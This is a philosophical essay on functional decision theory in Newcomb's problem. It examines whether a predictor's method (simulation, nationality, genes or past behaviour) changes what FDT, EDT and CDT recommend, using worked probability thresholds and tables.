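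These verdicts all depend on which arrows the graph contains. Adding an arrow from *F* to the cancer could make the same equation favor abstaining from smoking, and removing the arrow from *F* to the prediction would make it favor taking both boxes. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) states the general rule that FDT behaves just like CDT if the agent's action is the only variable that depends on her decision function.

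### An arrow that FDT rules out

The theory places one firm restriction on how to draw the graph. *Cheating Death in Damascus* explains it through Murder Lesion, a case in which an agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot. A fifth of the population has a lesion that makes people calmer but also makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Of those without it, 10% shoot, and they always hit. A hit is worth 10, a miss −30, and not shooting 0.

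These figures imply that two thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, so EDT values shooting at about −16.7 and recommends against it. But for someone with the ordinary 20% chance of having the lesion, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2.

Levinstein and Soares argue that it is a mistake to draw an arrow from the lesion to *F*, the output of the agent's decision procedure. *F* stands for the value of a fixed function on fixed inputs, and a lesion cannot change that value, just as it cannot change a sum. The lesion has to affect the act by some other route.

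In the version Levinstein and Soares work out, some people ignore their own reasoning, and the lesion affects whether they automatically shoot or hold back. FDT controls only the actions of people who follow their reasoning, and 20% of them have the lesion, the same rate as in the general population. FDT therefore recommends shooting. Levinstein and Soares accept that filling in the story differently could change the answer.

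The restriction also applies to the passport reader. Nationality cannot change what a given procedure returns for given inputs, so it can only be correlated with which procedures people use, what beliefs and goals they feed into them, or how often they follow the result. Someone from the two-boxing country who follows FDT may therefore be quite unlike the compatriots whose choices produced the statistics.

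### What justifies the arrow to the prediction?

In Newcomb's problem, the arrow from *F* to the prediction depends on Yudkowsky and Soares's assumption that the predictor builds a representation of the agent, which could be anything from notes on scratch paper to a computer simulation. Their calculation also requires the arrow to have a particular strength. The 99% in the story is a conditional probability, the share of people who take one box and find it full among all those who take one box. Theequation uses the probability that the box would be full if *F* were set to "one box". In their graph the two probabilities are equal because only *F* connects the act with the prediction. If nationality connected them instead, the conditional probability could still be 99%, but setting *F* would have no effect on the box.

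Before working through Newcomb's problem, Levinstein and Soares explicitly assume that the prediction depends in some way on the agent's algorithm. They then describe a predictor that looks only at eye colour, in a world where 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes. A blue-eyed agent who follows FDT and knows how the predictor works will also take both boxes. A commenter on the 2009 post had already suggested a similar predictor, which goes by the colour of a dot on the player's forehead. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) makes the same point about predictors that sort people into categories, and notes that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to have a very different method in mind.

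But elsewhere in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares appear to ask for much less. Death predicts which of two cities a man will be in and waits for him there. Death may know nothing about how the man thinks and simply look up his location in an appointment book. Levinstein and Soares hold that, "regardless of the means he employs", a reliable Death's choice will depend on the man's algorithm. But the eye-colour predictor could also have an excellent record.

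Both claims can be true only if "reliable" means more than "usually right so far". It would have to mean that the appointment book would have listed Aleppo if the man's reasoning had led him there. That is a reasonable definition, but it already includes the prediction's dependence on the person's reasoning, so counting a predictor's successes isn't enough to show that it is reliable in this sense. An unbroken record with people who reason in many different ways would be better evidence.

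In a footnote, Levinstein and Soares say that an agent can partly infer such dependencies from her conditional probabilities. This might work for the passport reader. One per cent of the citizens of the one-boxing country take both boxes. The passport reader fills the box for all of these two-boxers, but the simulator leaves it empty for nearly all of them, so a player who saw the record broken down by nationality could tell the two predictors apart. But she would have to know to check nationality, and Newcomb's problem gives her only the overall figures.

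Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to have a general method for finding the arrows in the graph. They first wrote their equation with an operator that would make a logical statement true and update everything else to fit, but they could not see how to define it, so they require the graph as an input. They call discovering the arrows from evidence "perhaps the largest open problem" for the theory, and are not sure that Pearl's framework can solve it satisfactorily.

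Proponents of functional decision theory point out that causal decision theory also needs a graph as input. They add that people are fairly good at noticing when someone is predicting them, so workable rules of thumb must exist.

The comparison with CDT is partly fair, since no decision theory has to explain where all of an agent's beliefs come from. But Yudkowsky and Soares themselves credit Pearl with a convincing account of how to infer causal structure, and say that nobody has an equivalent for the other kinds of dependence. In Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT needs to know that her act does not cause the prediction, and she can infer this because the prediction came first. FDT instead requires her to know whether the prediction depends on her procedure, which the usual description of the problem does not settle.

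### Setting the decision rule

A later version of the framework represents this missing fact explicitly. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) give each ordinary variable a second node, called its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to whatever influences it. The mechanism for a decision is the agent's decision rule, which is the same as her policy when the problem has only one decision. The mechanism for a prediction is the predictor's method.

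In their graph of Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the agent's decision rule to the predictor's mechanism. The main theories use the graph differently:

- EDT conditions on the decision. The decision is evidence about the rule, which is evidence about the predictor's mechanism and so about the money.
- CDT sets the decision, which cuts it off from the rule. The prediction stays as it was.
- FDT sets the rule. The change reaches the decision by one path and the prediction by another.

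FDT then maximizes E(*U* | do(*D̃* = *d̃*)), where *U* is utility, *D̃* is the agent's decision rule and *d̃* is a rule she could have. The formula does not condition on anything the agent has observed, so FDT also recommends one-boxing when both boxes are transparent.

MacDermott and colleagues distinguish two things that "setting the rule" could mean. It could mean physically altering this agent, or it could mean altering the abstract function wherever anything computes it. They treat FDT as making the logical change, and compare it with a version of CDT that sets the rule physically:

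| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| CDT applied to rules | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The two theories that set the rule disagree only about the twin prisoners. Changing one prisoner's brain doesn't affect the other prisoner, but changing the function they both compute changes what both will do. The theories agree about a predictor who examines the player, because an earlier physical change in the player would also have changed what the predictor found.

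For many predictors, then, the disputed arrow could be an ordinary causal one that an experiment could detect. An experimenter could assign decision rules to people at random before the predictor examines them, then check whether its predictions follow the assignments. The simulator's predictions would follow them, but the passport reader's would not. MacDermott and colleagues describe this random assignment as the way to obtain the graph that their version of CDT needs. They know of no such procedure for logical changes, and say that FDT therefore has an "epistemic problem", meaning that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how its followers could find out what they need to know.

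In their own examples, proponents of functional decision theory specify whether the prediction depends on the agent's decision rule. They recommend assuming that accurate predictions do, partly because some problems with transparent boxes become contradictory otherwise. This is a sensible way to write down a well-defined problem, but it does not help a player who knows only the predictor's record find out whether the predictor fits the description.

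Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, draws a graph of Newcomb's problem in which the prediction can depend on both the agent's traits, such as age, sex and education, and her way of deciding. The predictor might pick up effects of her decision theory, such as eye movements or neural activity. Sjölander thinks the usual description of the problem is consistent with an arrow from the decision theory to the prediction, but shows that the comparison between theories depends on how strong that influence is.

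To compare decision theories, Sjölander imagines a policy-maker who could get everyone to follow a chosen theory. Let Δ be the probability that the predictor would expect two-boxing if people followed a two-boxing theory, minus the probability that it would expect two-boxing if they followed a one-boxing theory. Switching everyone from two-boxing to one-boxing gains each person Δ × $1,000,000 on average and costs them $1,000. Two-boxing theories therefore do better if Δ is less than 0.001, and one-boxing theories do better if it is greater.

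Δ is 0.98 for a simulator that is right 99% of the time about each choice, and 0 for a passport reader with the same record. A predictor that relied mostly on passports but also watched the player's face might have a Δ of 0.02, and one-boxing would then still earn $19,000 more on average than two-boxing.

An agent who does not know the predictor's method is therefore uncertain about the graph itself, both about whether there is an arrow from her rule to the prediction and about how strong it is. *Cheating Death in Damascus* has a general form of FDT's equation for such an agent, again in a footnote:

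*U*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*Gᵢ*) × E(*V* | doᵢ(*F* = *a*)).

An agent who is unsure which graph is correct calculates the expected utility of each output in every graph *Gᵢ* she considers possible, then weights the results by how probable she thinks each graph is. Levinstein and Soares don't need this calculation because they treat the graph as known in all their cases. In Newcomb's problem, the agent would need it, and would have to base the probabilities *P*(*Gᵢ*) on her beliefs about how such predictors work.

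## What if the prediction rests on something other than the decision?

People often predict each other's choices without working through each other's reasoning. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill bases an objection to FDT on this. Scots might tend to take one box and the English both, and the predictor might know only where the player comes from. It might instead know how she has acted in the past, or it might have painted the transparent box green because green is her favourite colour and she will struggle to leave that box behind.

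The objection goes like this:

1. A predictor can do better than chance by using nationality, past behaviour or a favourite colour.
2. A predictor that works in one of these ways does not run the player's decision procedure or represent it.
3. FDT counts a correlation only if the prediction depends on the procedure. On the most natural reading, it should treat these correlations as merely statistical and recommend both boxes, as CDT does.
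4. Most of the ways in which someone could predict the player's choice are like this.
5. So FDT recommends two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, unless its defenders assert a dependence that they have not shown.
6. The appeal of one-boxing never seemed to rest on the predictor's method, so FDT loses much of the support that its defenders hoped to draw from the problem.

EDT recommends taking one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, so the predictor can be quite poor. If 55% of Scots take one box, 55% of the English take both, and equal numbers of each play, a predictor that fills the box for every Scot and nobody else is right 55% of the time, which is enough.

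Step 4 counts methods rather than the predictors a player is likely to meet. There may be a hundred crude ways to predict a choice and only a few that model the chooser, but few of the crude ones would be right 99% of the time. How probable each method is, and how an uncertain agent should respond, is a separate problem. The objection still has force if some crude predictors are accurate enough to create a Newcomb's problem, and they clearly could be.

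A defender of FDT might instead dispute step 2. Yudkowsky and Soares allow a representation of the agent to be as slight as notes on scratch paper, so the defender could argue that "she likes green, so she'll take the green box" is a very small model of the player. But the note records only her taste, and it would be the same if she weighed that taste against a million dollars and decided to leave the green box. MacAskill considers a similar defence, that the predictor need only run an algorithm *like* the player's, and replies that the predictor may know nothing about her except whether she is English or Scottish.

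The defender could also insist that the prediction depends on her decision anyway. MacAskill answers that nobody can check this without an account of what else would change if her procedure gave a different output. Until someone provides that account, he says, FDT promises a new decision theory but doesn't yet supply one.

### Taking both boxes from the passport reader

Many supporters of FDT accept two-boxing against these predictors, as Levinstein and Soares do for one that relies on eye colour. One commenter on MacAskill's critique thinks two-boxing is obviously right in the nationality case. Another commenter, who edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, says the answer depends on whether the predictor uses features she can control by deciding. Simulating her is just one realistic way for a predictor to do that.

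*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a 2026 essay, builds this answer into a modified version of FDT. An agent who follows it does what CDT recommends unless she can find another process that probably mirrors her own decision-making and can gain by acting on the match. A simulation of her would qualify. If the predictor goes by her nationality instead, she takes both boxes, because her nationality stays the same whatever she decides.

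Breaking the winnings down by country makes this look sensible. Suppose the passport reader is right about 99% of each group, as before, with Scots as the one-boxing country:

| | Took one box | Took both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Scots | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| English | $0 | $1,000 |
| Average over everyone | $990,000 | $11,000 |

One-boxers are richer overall because nearly all of them are Scots. But among both Scots and English players, those who take both boxes get $1,000 more than those who take one.

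Yudkowsky describes a medical case with the same pattern. People who chew gum die of throat abscesses far more often than people who don't, because a gene called CGTA causes both the abscesses and a tendency to chew gum. Chewing gum itself protects the throat. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of abstainers die. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Anyone who would keep chewing after seeing these figures has a similar reason to take both of the passport reader's boxes.

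The table illustrates the view of FDT's supporters but doesn't prove it. A causal decision theorist will point out that the same kind of table, with the rows "box full" and "box empty", favours two-boxing against the simulator. Supporters of FDT must therefore explain why a player may hold her nationality fixed when she compares her options, but not the contents of a box that a simulation of her helped to fill. They answer that the contents would have been different if her procedure had returned something else.

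MacAskill responds in step 6 that if the predictor's method matters this much, FDT no longer captures the intuition that made people want to one-box.

This is a good criticism of one popular argument, that one-boxers get rich. That is just as true of people who meet the passport reader as of people who meet the simulator, so anyone who one-boxes for that reason alone should do so in both cases. But supporters of FDT could never rely on that argument alone, because they already had to say that ending up better off doesn't always count in favor of the decision. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) points out in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that people who follow EDT also tend to end up healthier in the smoking lesion problem, where FDT recommends smoking.

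The intuition may also depend on the predictor's method. Nozick's predictor is a visitor from another planet, and Yudkowsky's is a superintelligence that has been right about a thousand people similar to the player. Readers of either version probably imagine a predictor that understands the player, rather than a clerk who checks her passport. A fair test of step 6 would be to give people a version with each kind of predictor and compare how many take one box.

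You don't have to support FDT to think the predictor's method matters. Pollock (2010), in *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem*, argues that the standard arguments on both sides are incomplete. Pollock thinks that considering how the predictor makes its prediction yields a more complete argument, which supports a form of CDT.

FDT's supporters have a further reason to accept two-boxing here. Nozick, who favoured taking both boxes, asked one-boxers to explain how Newcomb's problem differs from cases like the gum-chewing gene, where most people choose the option that is better whether or not they have the gene. Yudkowsky thinks this was the right question, and he and Soares later answer that the predictor reasons about the agent, while a gene or lesion does not. If that is the difference, they can hardly recommend one-boxing against a predictor that only looks at genes.

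Demski similarly distinguishes "evidential" from "functional" Newcomb problems. The version with transparent boxes is functional but not evidential, because the prediction depends on the player's procedure even though her choice is no longer evidence about what is in the box. Demski expects some problems to be evidential but not functional, and thinks supporters of FDT would prefer not to one-box in those.

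### If other people would have chosen differently too

Demski also suggests that nationality may be more connected to the decision than it looks. Presumably something makes Scots and the English choose differently. In Demski's example, the player is a Scot who takes both boxes, partly because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children. If her reasoning had led her to take one box, the other Scots who read the tale might have done the same. That would have changed the statistics for Scots, and perhaps the prediction. Demski adds that 10% may be too few to change the prediction.

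Whether the fairy tale's readers can change the prediction through their choices depends on how the predictor uses its statistics. Suppose it fills the box for Scots if more than half of them one-box. The readers can then change the prediction only if the share of one-boxers is at most 50% without them and above 50% with them. If they make up 10% of Scots, that share can't be more than 60%. If 99% of Scots one-box, at least 49% of Scots would have to reason as the player does before their choices could change the prediction. This kind of dependence is therefore hardest to get when nationality predicts people's choices very well.

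But the million is so much larger than the thousand that a weak dependence could still matter. If the predictor fills each Scot's box with a probability equal to the share of Scots who one-box, 10% of Scots switching to one-boxing would raise that probability by 0.1, which is worth $100,000 to her. One-boxing would be worthwhile if more than 0.1% of Scots would choose as she does. Even if the predictor goes by the majority, she might not know how close the numbers are, like a voter in an election that could be tight. One-boxing would then be worthwhile if it had more than a one in a thousand chance of changing the majority.

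This is a real possibility, but only if the other readers share her decision procedure and not just a background influence. If the fairy tale left them all with a vague fondness for collecting boxes, it would be like the gene that makes people chew gum, and her reaching a different conclusion would not imply that they would too.

The people in the predictor's records also need to have faced the same question as the player. A player who knows that the predictor uses nationality has information that those people may have lacked. Someone following a single decision procedure could take one box if she thinks the predictor simulates her, but both if she knows it reads her passport. Her decision is then connected only with the decisions of people who knew what she knows.

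When those people are numerous, Demski's point complicates the advice to take both boxes. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* suggests that as Scots come to understand the situation, they will two-box while the predictor still expects them to one-box, and will get $1,001,000 each. That works as long as few of them two-box or the predictor never updates its figures. If most Scots followed this reasoning and the figures included their choices, the predictor would expect Scots to two-box and they would get $1,000 each. They would then be in much the same position as the psychological twins in the prisoner's dilemma, and under FDT they should one-box.

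The same could happen if the predictor relies on a gene. Nobody's decision would change who carries the gene, but the predictor must have learned from somewhere that carriers take both boxes. If it learned this from earlier players who reason as the present player does, it would have learned a different rule had that shared reasoning been different. Reasoning has no such influence in the smoking lesion problem, because the lesion causes cancer whatever anyone has learned about smokers.

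### Does FDT take both boxes too often?

Demski sympathizes with the objection and agrees that FDT seems to two-box more often than its supporters would like. Simple formal theories that resemble FDT two-box in what he calls "Agent Simulates Predictor" problems, where the agent can work out what the predictor's program will do. He thinks future versions of the theory must fix this, but he doesn't consider it a reason to abandon the theory. One-boxing against a strong predictor is the easier problem, and once researchers have solved it, they can look for an idea of dependence that covers more cases.

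It is hard to know how far to extend policy evaluation. Bentham's Bulldog considers a player who asks how much money she would expect to have after learning that her algorithm will return "one box". She would one-box against nearly any accurate predictor, even one that looks for a gene, because her algorithm's output would be evidence about whether she has the gene. But the same reasoning would lead her to refuse to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. Her rule is a version of evidential decision theory that evaluates policies.

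If FDT's supporters broadened the idea of dependence enough to satisfy MacAskill completely, they would therefore lose the case they use against EDT. Demski's concession makes more sense for predictors that respond to the player's reasoning in ways that current versions of FDT miss. It doesn't show that anyone should one-box against a passport reader, but it does support MacAskill's complaint about the promissory note, because nobody can yet say what the finished theory would recommend in the intermediate cases.

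### Would a different choice make the predictor wrong?

Even without a finished theory, a player could tell the cases apart by asking how easily she can make the predictor wrong, as a commenter on MacAskill's critique suggests. The passport reader predicts that a Scot will take one box, so a Scot can make it wrong by taking both. If the predictor simulates the player, the simulation will take both boxes when she does, and the prediction will be right.

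The result is the same if the predictor relies on a gene instead of a passport. Bentham's Bulldog describes a gene that correlates 99.9% with two-boxing. The predictor puts $3,000 in the opaque box for people without the gene and leaves it empty for people with it. The other box holds $1,000. A carrier who takes only the opaque box gets nothing, even though the predictor was wrong about them.

Bentham's Bulldog then imagines a second predictor, which simulates the player with 99.9% accuracy and is wrong only about people whose choice doesn't match their gene. The two predictors always agree. Bentham's Bulldog thinks FDT recommends taking both boxes against the gene reader and one box against the simulator, and finds this absurd because both predictors put the same amount in the box.

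A commenter on LessWrong replies that FDT recommends taking both boxes in each case. If a carrier decided to take one box, the gene reader would wrongly predict that she would take both. The simulator would make the same mistake, because the two predictors are assumed to agree. The simulation therefore returns "both boxes" for every carrier, whatever she decides, so it is in effect a test for the gene. This reply assumes that the predictors would also have agreed if people had chosen differently. If they have merely agreed about everyone so far, a different choice could make the gene reader's prediction wrong but not the simulator's.

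The rule of thumb helps explain FDT, but it won't persuade a critic. A causal decision theorist thinks a player could make even the simulator wrong, because it has already made its prediction and she can still take either option. To conclude that she couldn't, you have to imagine a different choice the way FDT does, with her procedure returning "both boxes" everywhere it runs, including inside the simulation.

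The prediction may also depend only partly on how the player decides. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* discusses a shrewd person with a good gut sense for who will take one box, and suggests that the player should usually take both boxes and let the shrewd person predict this correctly. That seems wrong for the usual prizes, since Sjölander's comparison favours one-boxing even when the player's way of deciding only slightly influences the prediction. The advice is more plausible when the large prize is $3,000, because one-boxing is then worthwhile only if it makes a full box at least 33.4 percentage points more likely.

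### Would a commitment have changed the prediction?

A second test, which a causal decision theorist can accept, is whether it would help to bind oneself in advance. This is what separated Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion. In Yudkowsky's earlier version, humans have evolved an ability to make unbreakable resolutions. The predictor can read a resolved mind as easily as an undecided one, so it puts the million in the box if a person has resolved to take only that box. Resolving not to chew gum, however, doesn't change a person's genes.

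Resolving to one-box doesn't change a player's nationality. She might do better to change the feature the predictor uses. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* considers whether the English could make a fortune by faking Scottish accents. They could if the accents fooled the predictor, but then the predictor would be using accent, not nationality. An English player who got the million this way could still take both boxes.

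The commitment test could also be run as a real experiment, much like the random assignment of decision rules that MacDermott and colleagues describe. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* likewise recommends randomised trials to find out whether a predictor bases its predictions on the agent's decision process or just on a gene.

But the test misses some cases that count as dependence under FDT. Neither of the twin prisoners can change the other's choice by making a resolution, yet under FDT both should cooperate. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* admits that even someone who always acts as she would have committed to act needs the right view of what would have been different, for instance when she faces an agent similar but not identical to her.

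The test can mislead in the other direction too. A predictor might check a public register of people who have signed a one-boxing pledge, and fill the box only for them. Signing would have been a good idea. But a player who never heard about the register gains nothing by one-boxing now, because the prediction depends on whether she signed, not on what her procedure returns when she sees the boxes.

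These mismatches give some support to the post *preferences:decision theory :: data:code*. It accepts that Newcomb's problem and the gum problem differ, but denies that the usefulness of committing in advance is the fundamental reason.

A two-boxer can accept that the commitment would have worked and still take both boxes. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, compares Newcomb's problem with the toxin puzzle and argues that in both, you can have a reason to intend to do something without having a reason to do it. Schwarz also doubts that being a one-boxer is better overall, since this disposition could matter in other situations too. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of a predictor who pays a million dollars to people who would two-box in Newcomb's problem. A player could share both doubts and still use the test to find out whether a particular predictor would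 have responded to her commitment.

### Why past behaviour is the hard case

The two tests agree about a simulator, a nationality and a gene, but past behaviour is more complicated:

| What the predictor uses | Would a different choice make it wrong? | Would an earlier commitment have changed the prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| A simulation of the player | No | Yes, if made before the scan |
| Nationality | Yes | No |
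| A gene | Yes | No |
| Past behaviour | Yes, unless her earlier choices would have differed too | Yes, if made before those choices |

Suppose the predictor has watched the player take one box ten times and expects her to do so again. If she takes both this time, the prediction is wrong. A resolution she made this morning wouldn't have changed her record, but one made before the first round would have.

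This is hard for FDT because her own decision procedure may have produced the record. If each earlier round gave her the same problem and the same information, her past selves are like the twin in the prisoner's dilemma. If she supposes that her procedure returns "both boxes" for this input now, she must also suppose that it did so then. The predictor would then have seen her take both boxes ten times and left the opaque box empty, so under FDT she should take only the opaque box.

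This predictor only has to count. It doesn't run or represent her decision procedure, but the prediction still depends on that procedure, just as the scribe's note depends on the calculator. So step 2 of MacAskill's objection can be true even though the conclusion drawn from it in step 3 is wrong.

But the information is rarely the same each time. A player usually remembers the earlier rounds and may know that this one is the last. Suppose there are ten rounds, the box is full in the first, and after that the predictor fills it only if she one-boxed in the round before. Taking one box nine times and then both gets her $10,001,000, compared with $10,000,000 for one-boxing throughout and $1,010,000 for two-boxing throughout. CDT and FDT agree that she should take both boxes in the last round, because "this is round ten" is a new input and her response to it affects no other round. If she forgot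 each round as soon as it ended and couldn't tell which one she was in, she couldn't single out the last, and one-boxing every time would be much better than two-boxing every time.

Real predictors would often rely on behaviour that has less to do with boxes. Suppose a predictor knows only that the player keeps inconvenient promises and tips waiters in cities she will never visit again. She may have done these things because of the same reasoning that now inclines her to take one box. If a decision procedure that returned "both boxes" today would also have left some of those waiters without a tip, the prediction depends on that procedure at least slightly. With a million dollars at stake, that is enough for FDT to recommend one box. But she may simply be generous, and would have tipped whatever she thought about Newcomb's problem. In that case, the predictor is like the passport reader, and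 FDT recommends taking both boxes. Her record of tips is the same either way, and FDT has no rule for determining which explanation is right.

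## How should an agent choose when it does not know the predictor's method?

A player who does not know whether the predictor simulated her or read her passport can still assign a probability to each. Let *q* be her probability that the prediction tracks her decision procedure, and let *p* be the accuracy of such a prediction. With probability 1 − *q*, the predictor relied on a fixed trait instead. In that case, the opaque box is full with probability *r*, whatever her procedure returns.

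The general form of FDT's equation weights each possible graph by its probability. Applied here, it gives:

- One-boxing: *q* × *p* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *q*) × *r* × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: *q* × (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 + (1 − *q*) × *r* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The terms containing *r* cancel, so FDT recommends one-boxing when

*q*(2*p* − 1) × $1,000,000 > $1,000.

If a tracking prediction would be 99% accurate, *q* has to be above about 0.1%, or one chance in 980. The threshold rises as the large prize shrinks or the accuracy falls:

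| Large prize | *p* = 0.99 | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 0.10% | 0.125% | 0.5% |
| $100,000 | 1.0% | 1.25% | 5% |
| $10,000 | 10.2% | 12.5% | 50% |
| $2,000 | 51% | 62.5% | Never one-box |

With the usual prizes, the player can be almost certain that the predictor just reads her passport and still have reason to take one box. This weakens MacAskill's point that most ways of predicting a choice ignore the chooser's reasoning. Even if 99 out of 100 equally likely methods ignored it, *q*, the probability that the predictor tracks her reasoning, would be 1%, ten times what she needs to justify taking one box. The nationality objection remains just as strong when she knows how the predictor works, or when the prizes are close in value. If the opaque box can hold only $2,000, she should take both boxes unless she thinks tracking is slightly more likely than not.

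*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals* (2020) proves the related result that one-boxing is best only if the player expects the predictor's extra data to remove enough of its uncertainty about her decision. This condition concerns only how much the predictor learns, so an informative passport could meet it even though the prediction would not track her procedure.

The factor 2*p* − 1 can be read as the probability that the predictor copies the player's choice, since a predictor that does so with that probability and otherwise tosses a fair coin is right with probability *p*. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) builds its simulated predictor this way. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) similarly models a 75% accurate predictor as one that tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate the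 player or fill the box at random. Under FDT, what she thinks is a 50% chance of facing a perfect simulator, with the box otherwise filled at random, is therefore worth exactly as much to her as the certainty of facing a 75% accurate one.

### What EDT and CDT do with the same uncertainty

A follower of EDT also counts what her choice tells her about her own traits. Let *t* be the accuracy of a trait-based prediction, for one-boxers and two-boxers alike, and suppose that her choice is no evidence about which method the predictor used. She should one-box when

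[*q*(2*p* − 1) + (1 − *q*)(2*t* − 1)] × $1,000,000 > $1,000.

EDT adds the second term in the brackets. If both kinds of prediction are 99% accurate, the left side is $980,000 whatever *q* is, so she does not need to consider the method. If the large prize is $2,000, the left side is $1,960, and EDT recommends one box even if she is certain that the predictor used a trait.

The extra term disappears if she already knows her trait and how the predictor uses it. In Neal's game-show example, the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can infer before choosing that the opaque box is empty. Her choice gives her no further evidence about the box, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both. More often, a player knows a lot about herself but not which facts the predictor used, so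 the term remains.

CDT also has a tradition of averaging over possible structures. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, develops David Lewis's version of the theory, in which an agent considers several hypotheses about what depends causally on her act and weights each by her credence in it. Stern points out that a rule that applies only when the agent knows what her act can influence would give no advice to someone who is unsure. FDT's weighted equation also averages over hypotheses about dependence, but they can include dependence that isn't causal. If the player's act can't causally influence the prediction under any hypothesis she considers, CDT recommends taking two boxes for any *q*.

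*q* can matter to a causal decision theorist in one way. If the predictor may have run a full simulation of the player, she may be the simulation, and her choice may then cause the predictor to fill the box. Neal argues from this that CDT recommends one-boxing against a predictor that simulates people's thoughts in enough detail. The threshold depends on the probability she should give to being the simulated copy. In the 75% case, there is one copy of her if the predictor doesn't simulate her and two if it does. She might give each possibility a probability of one half and split the second half equally between the two copies, which makes her 25% likely to be simulated. Or she might divide the expected number of simulated copies by the expected total number of copies, which gives one third.

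Suppose that she cares only about what the real player receives, and that any simulation would be perfect. If she is the simulated player, one-boxing gains the real player $1,000,000. If she is the real player, it costs her $1,000. CDT recommends one-boxing when *q* is above about 0.2% by the first method of counting, or above exactly 0.1% by the second, which is also FDT's threshold. CDT and FDT can therefore agree about simulators, but only if the simulation is detailed enough for the player to wonder whether she is in it, which notes on scratch paper would not be.

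### What a record of predictions can show

A player who wants more than a guess at *q* could look at the predictor's record. Suppose that 1,000 people have played, 500 from a country where most people take one box and 500 from a country where most take both. In each country, 90% follow the national tendency. That leaves 100 exceptions. Compare the passport reader with a tracking predictor that is right about 90% of people of every kind:

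| | 900 who followed their country's tendency | 100 exceptions | All players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passport reader | 900 right | 0 right | 90% right |
| Tracking predictor | 810 right | 90 right | 90% right |

Both predictors are also right about 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers, so a player cannot tell them apart by overall accuracy, but she can by how they predict the exceptions. A single correctly predicted exception rules out a predictor that uses only passports. A wrongly predicted exception is ten times as likely with the passport reader as with the tracking predictor, so it divides the odds in favour of tracking by ten. If she starts with even odds and learns of three exceptions, all predicted wrongly, her *q* falls to about 0.1%. That is just below the 0.125% she needs when *p* is 0.9, so under FDT she should take both boxes.

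If the predictor gets these exceptions right, that is good evidence against the passport reader but weaker evidence for tracking, because someone who is unusual for her country may be typical in other ways. Neal describes predictors that combine traits, such as birthplace, height, brain volume and whether the person has taken a philosophy course. Twenty yes-or-no traits define more than a million categories. A predictor with that much data could get most of the national exceptions right without modelling anyone's reasoning. The most informative cases are people who share every trait the predictor might have used but still chose differently, and such people become rarer as the list of traits grows.

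Overall accuracy does matter once the player has some idea of how well traits predict choices. In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the rest belong to a category in which 55% do. A predictor that always guesses the more common choice in each category is right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. A predictor that must be equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers can reach at most 77%.

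Real data are scarce. Neal discusses an experiment in which the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky falsely told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers to prisoner's dilemma questions. Of the 40, 65% took one box. They later found a simple rule, based on those earlier answers, that would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Since Shafir and Tversky chose the rule to fit the same 40 people, it would probably do worse with new ones.

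If traits and past answers usually give accuracies like these, a 99% record is a reason to suspect that the predictor uses something closer to simulation. Suppose the player starts with a *q* of 0.1% and thinks that every tracking predictor would achieve such a record but only one in a thousand trait-based predictors would. The record then raises *q* to about 50%. Neal goes further and argues that only a simulation of people's thoughts could make almost perfect predictions. That may be too strong for some groups of players, because if every player had published a paper on Newcomb's problem, a predictor could do very well by reading the papers.

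A player would learn more about the predictor's method if she could run her own tests, either by assigning decision rules to people at random or by facing the same predictor many times. In the usual problem she has only the predictor's past record, which may not cover people like her.

### Does the record apply to someone who thinks about decision theory?

Most of the recorded players have presumably never compared decision theories or calculated a *q*. If people who reason like the player make up 1% of the record, a predictor could be right 99% of the time and wrong about every one of them. Neal notes that this worry is more plausible when the predictor is less accurate. A player facing a 90% accurate predictor may well suspect that she is among the 10% it gets wrong, but at 99.99% she would have to think herself very unusual to suspect the same.

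In a variation on the game-show story, Neal imagines that the philosophy student used to be a military intelligence officer. She doesn't know what her fellow students usually choose, so her own choice could be evidence about their choices. But if she thinks her background makes her atypical, the predictor's 99% success with philosophy students is little evidence about her own case.

Doubts about whether the player belongs in the record should lower *t* more than *p*. A good simulator should work on unusual people too, because it follows whatever reasoning they use, but the passport reader has no basis for predicting people who reason differently from their compatriots. As *t* falls to one half, EDT's extra term shrinks to zero and its advice comes to match FDT's. FDT's advice barely changes. Even if the player thinks a tracking predictor would be only 60% accurate about someone like her,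 a *q* of 0.5% is high enough with the usual prizes.

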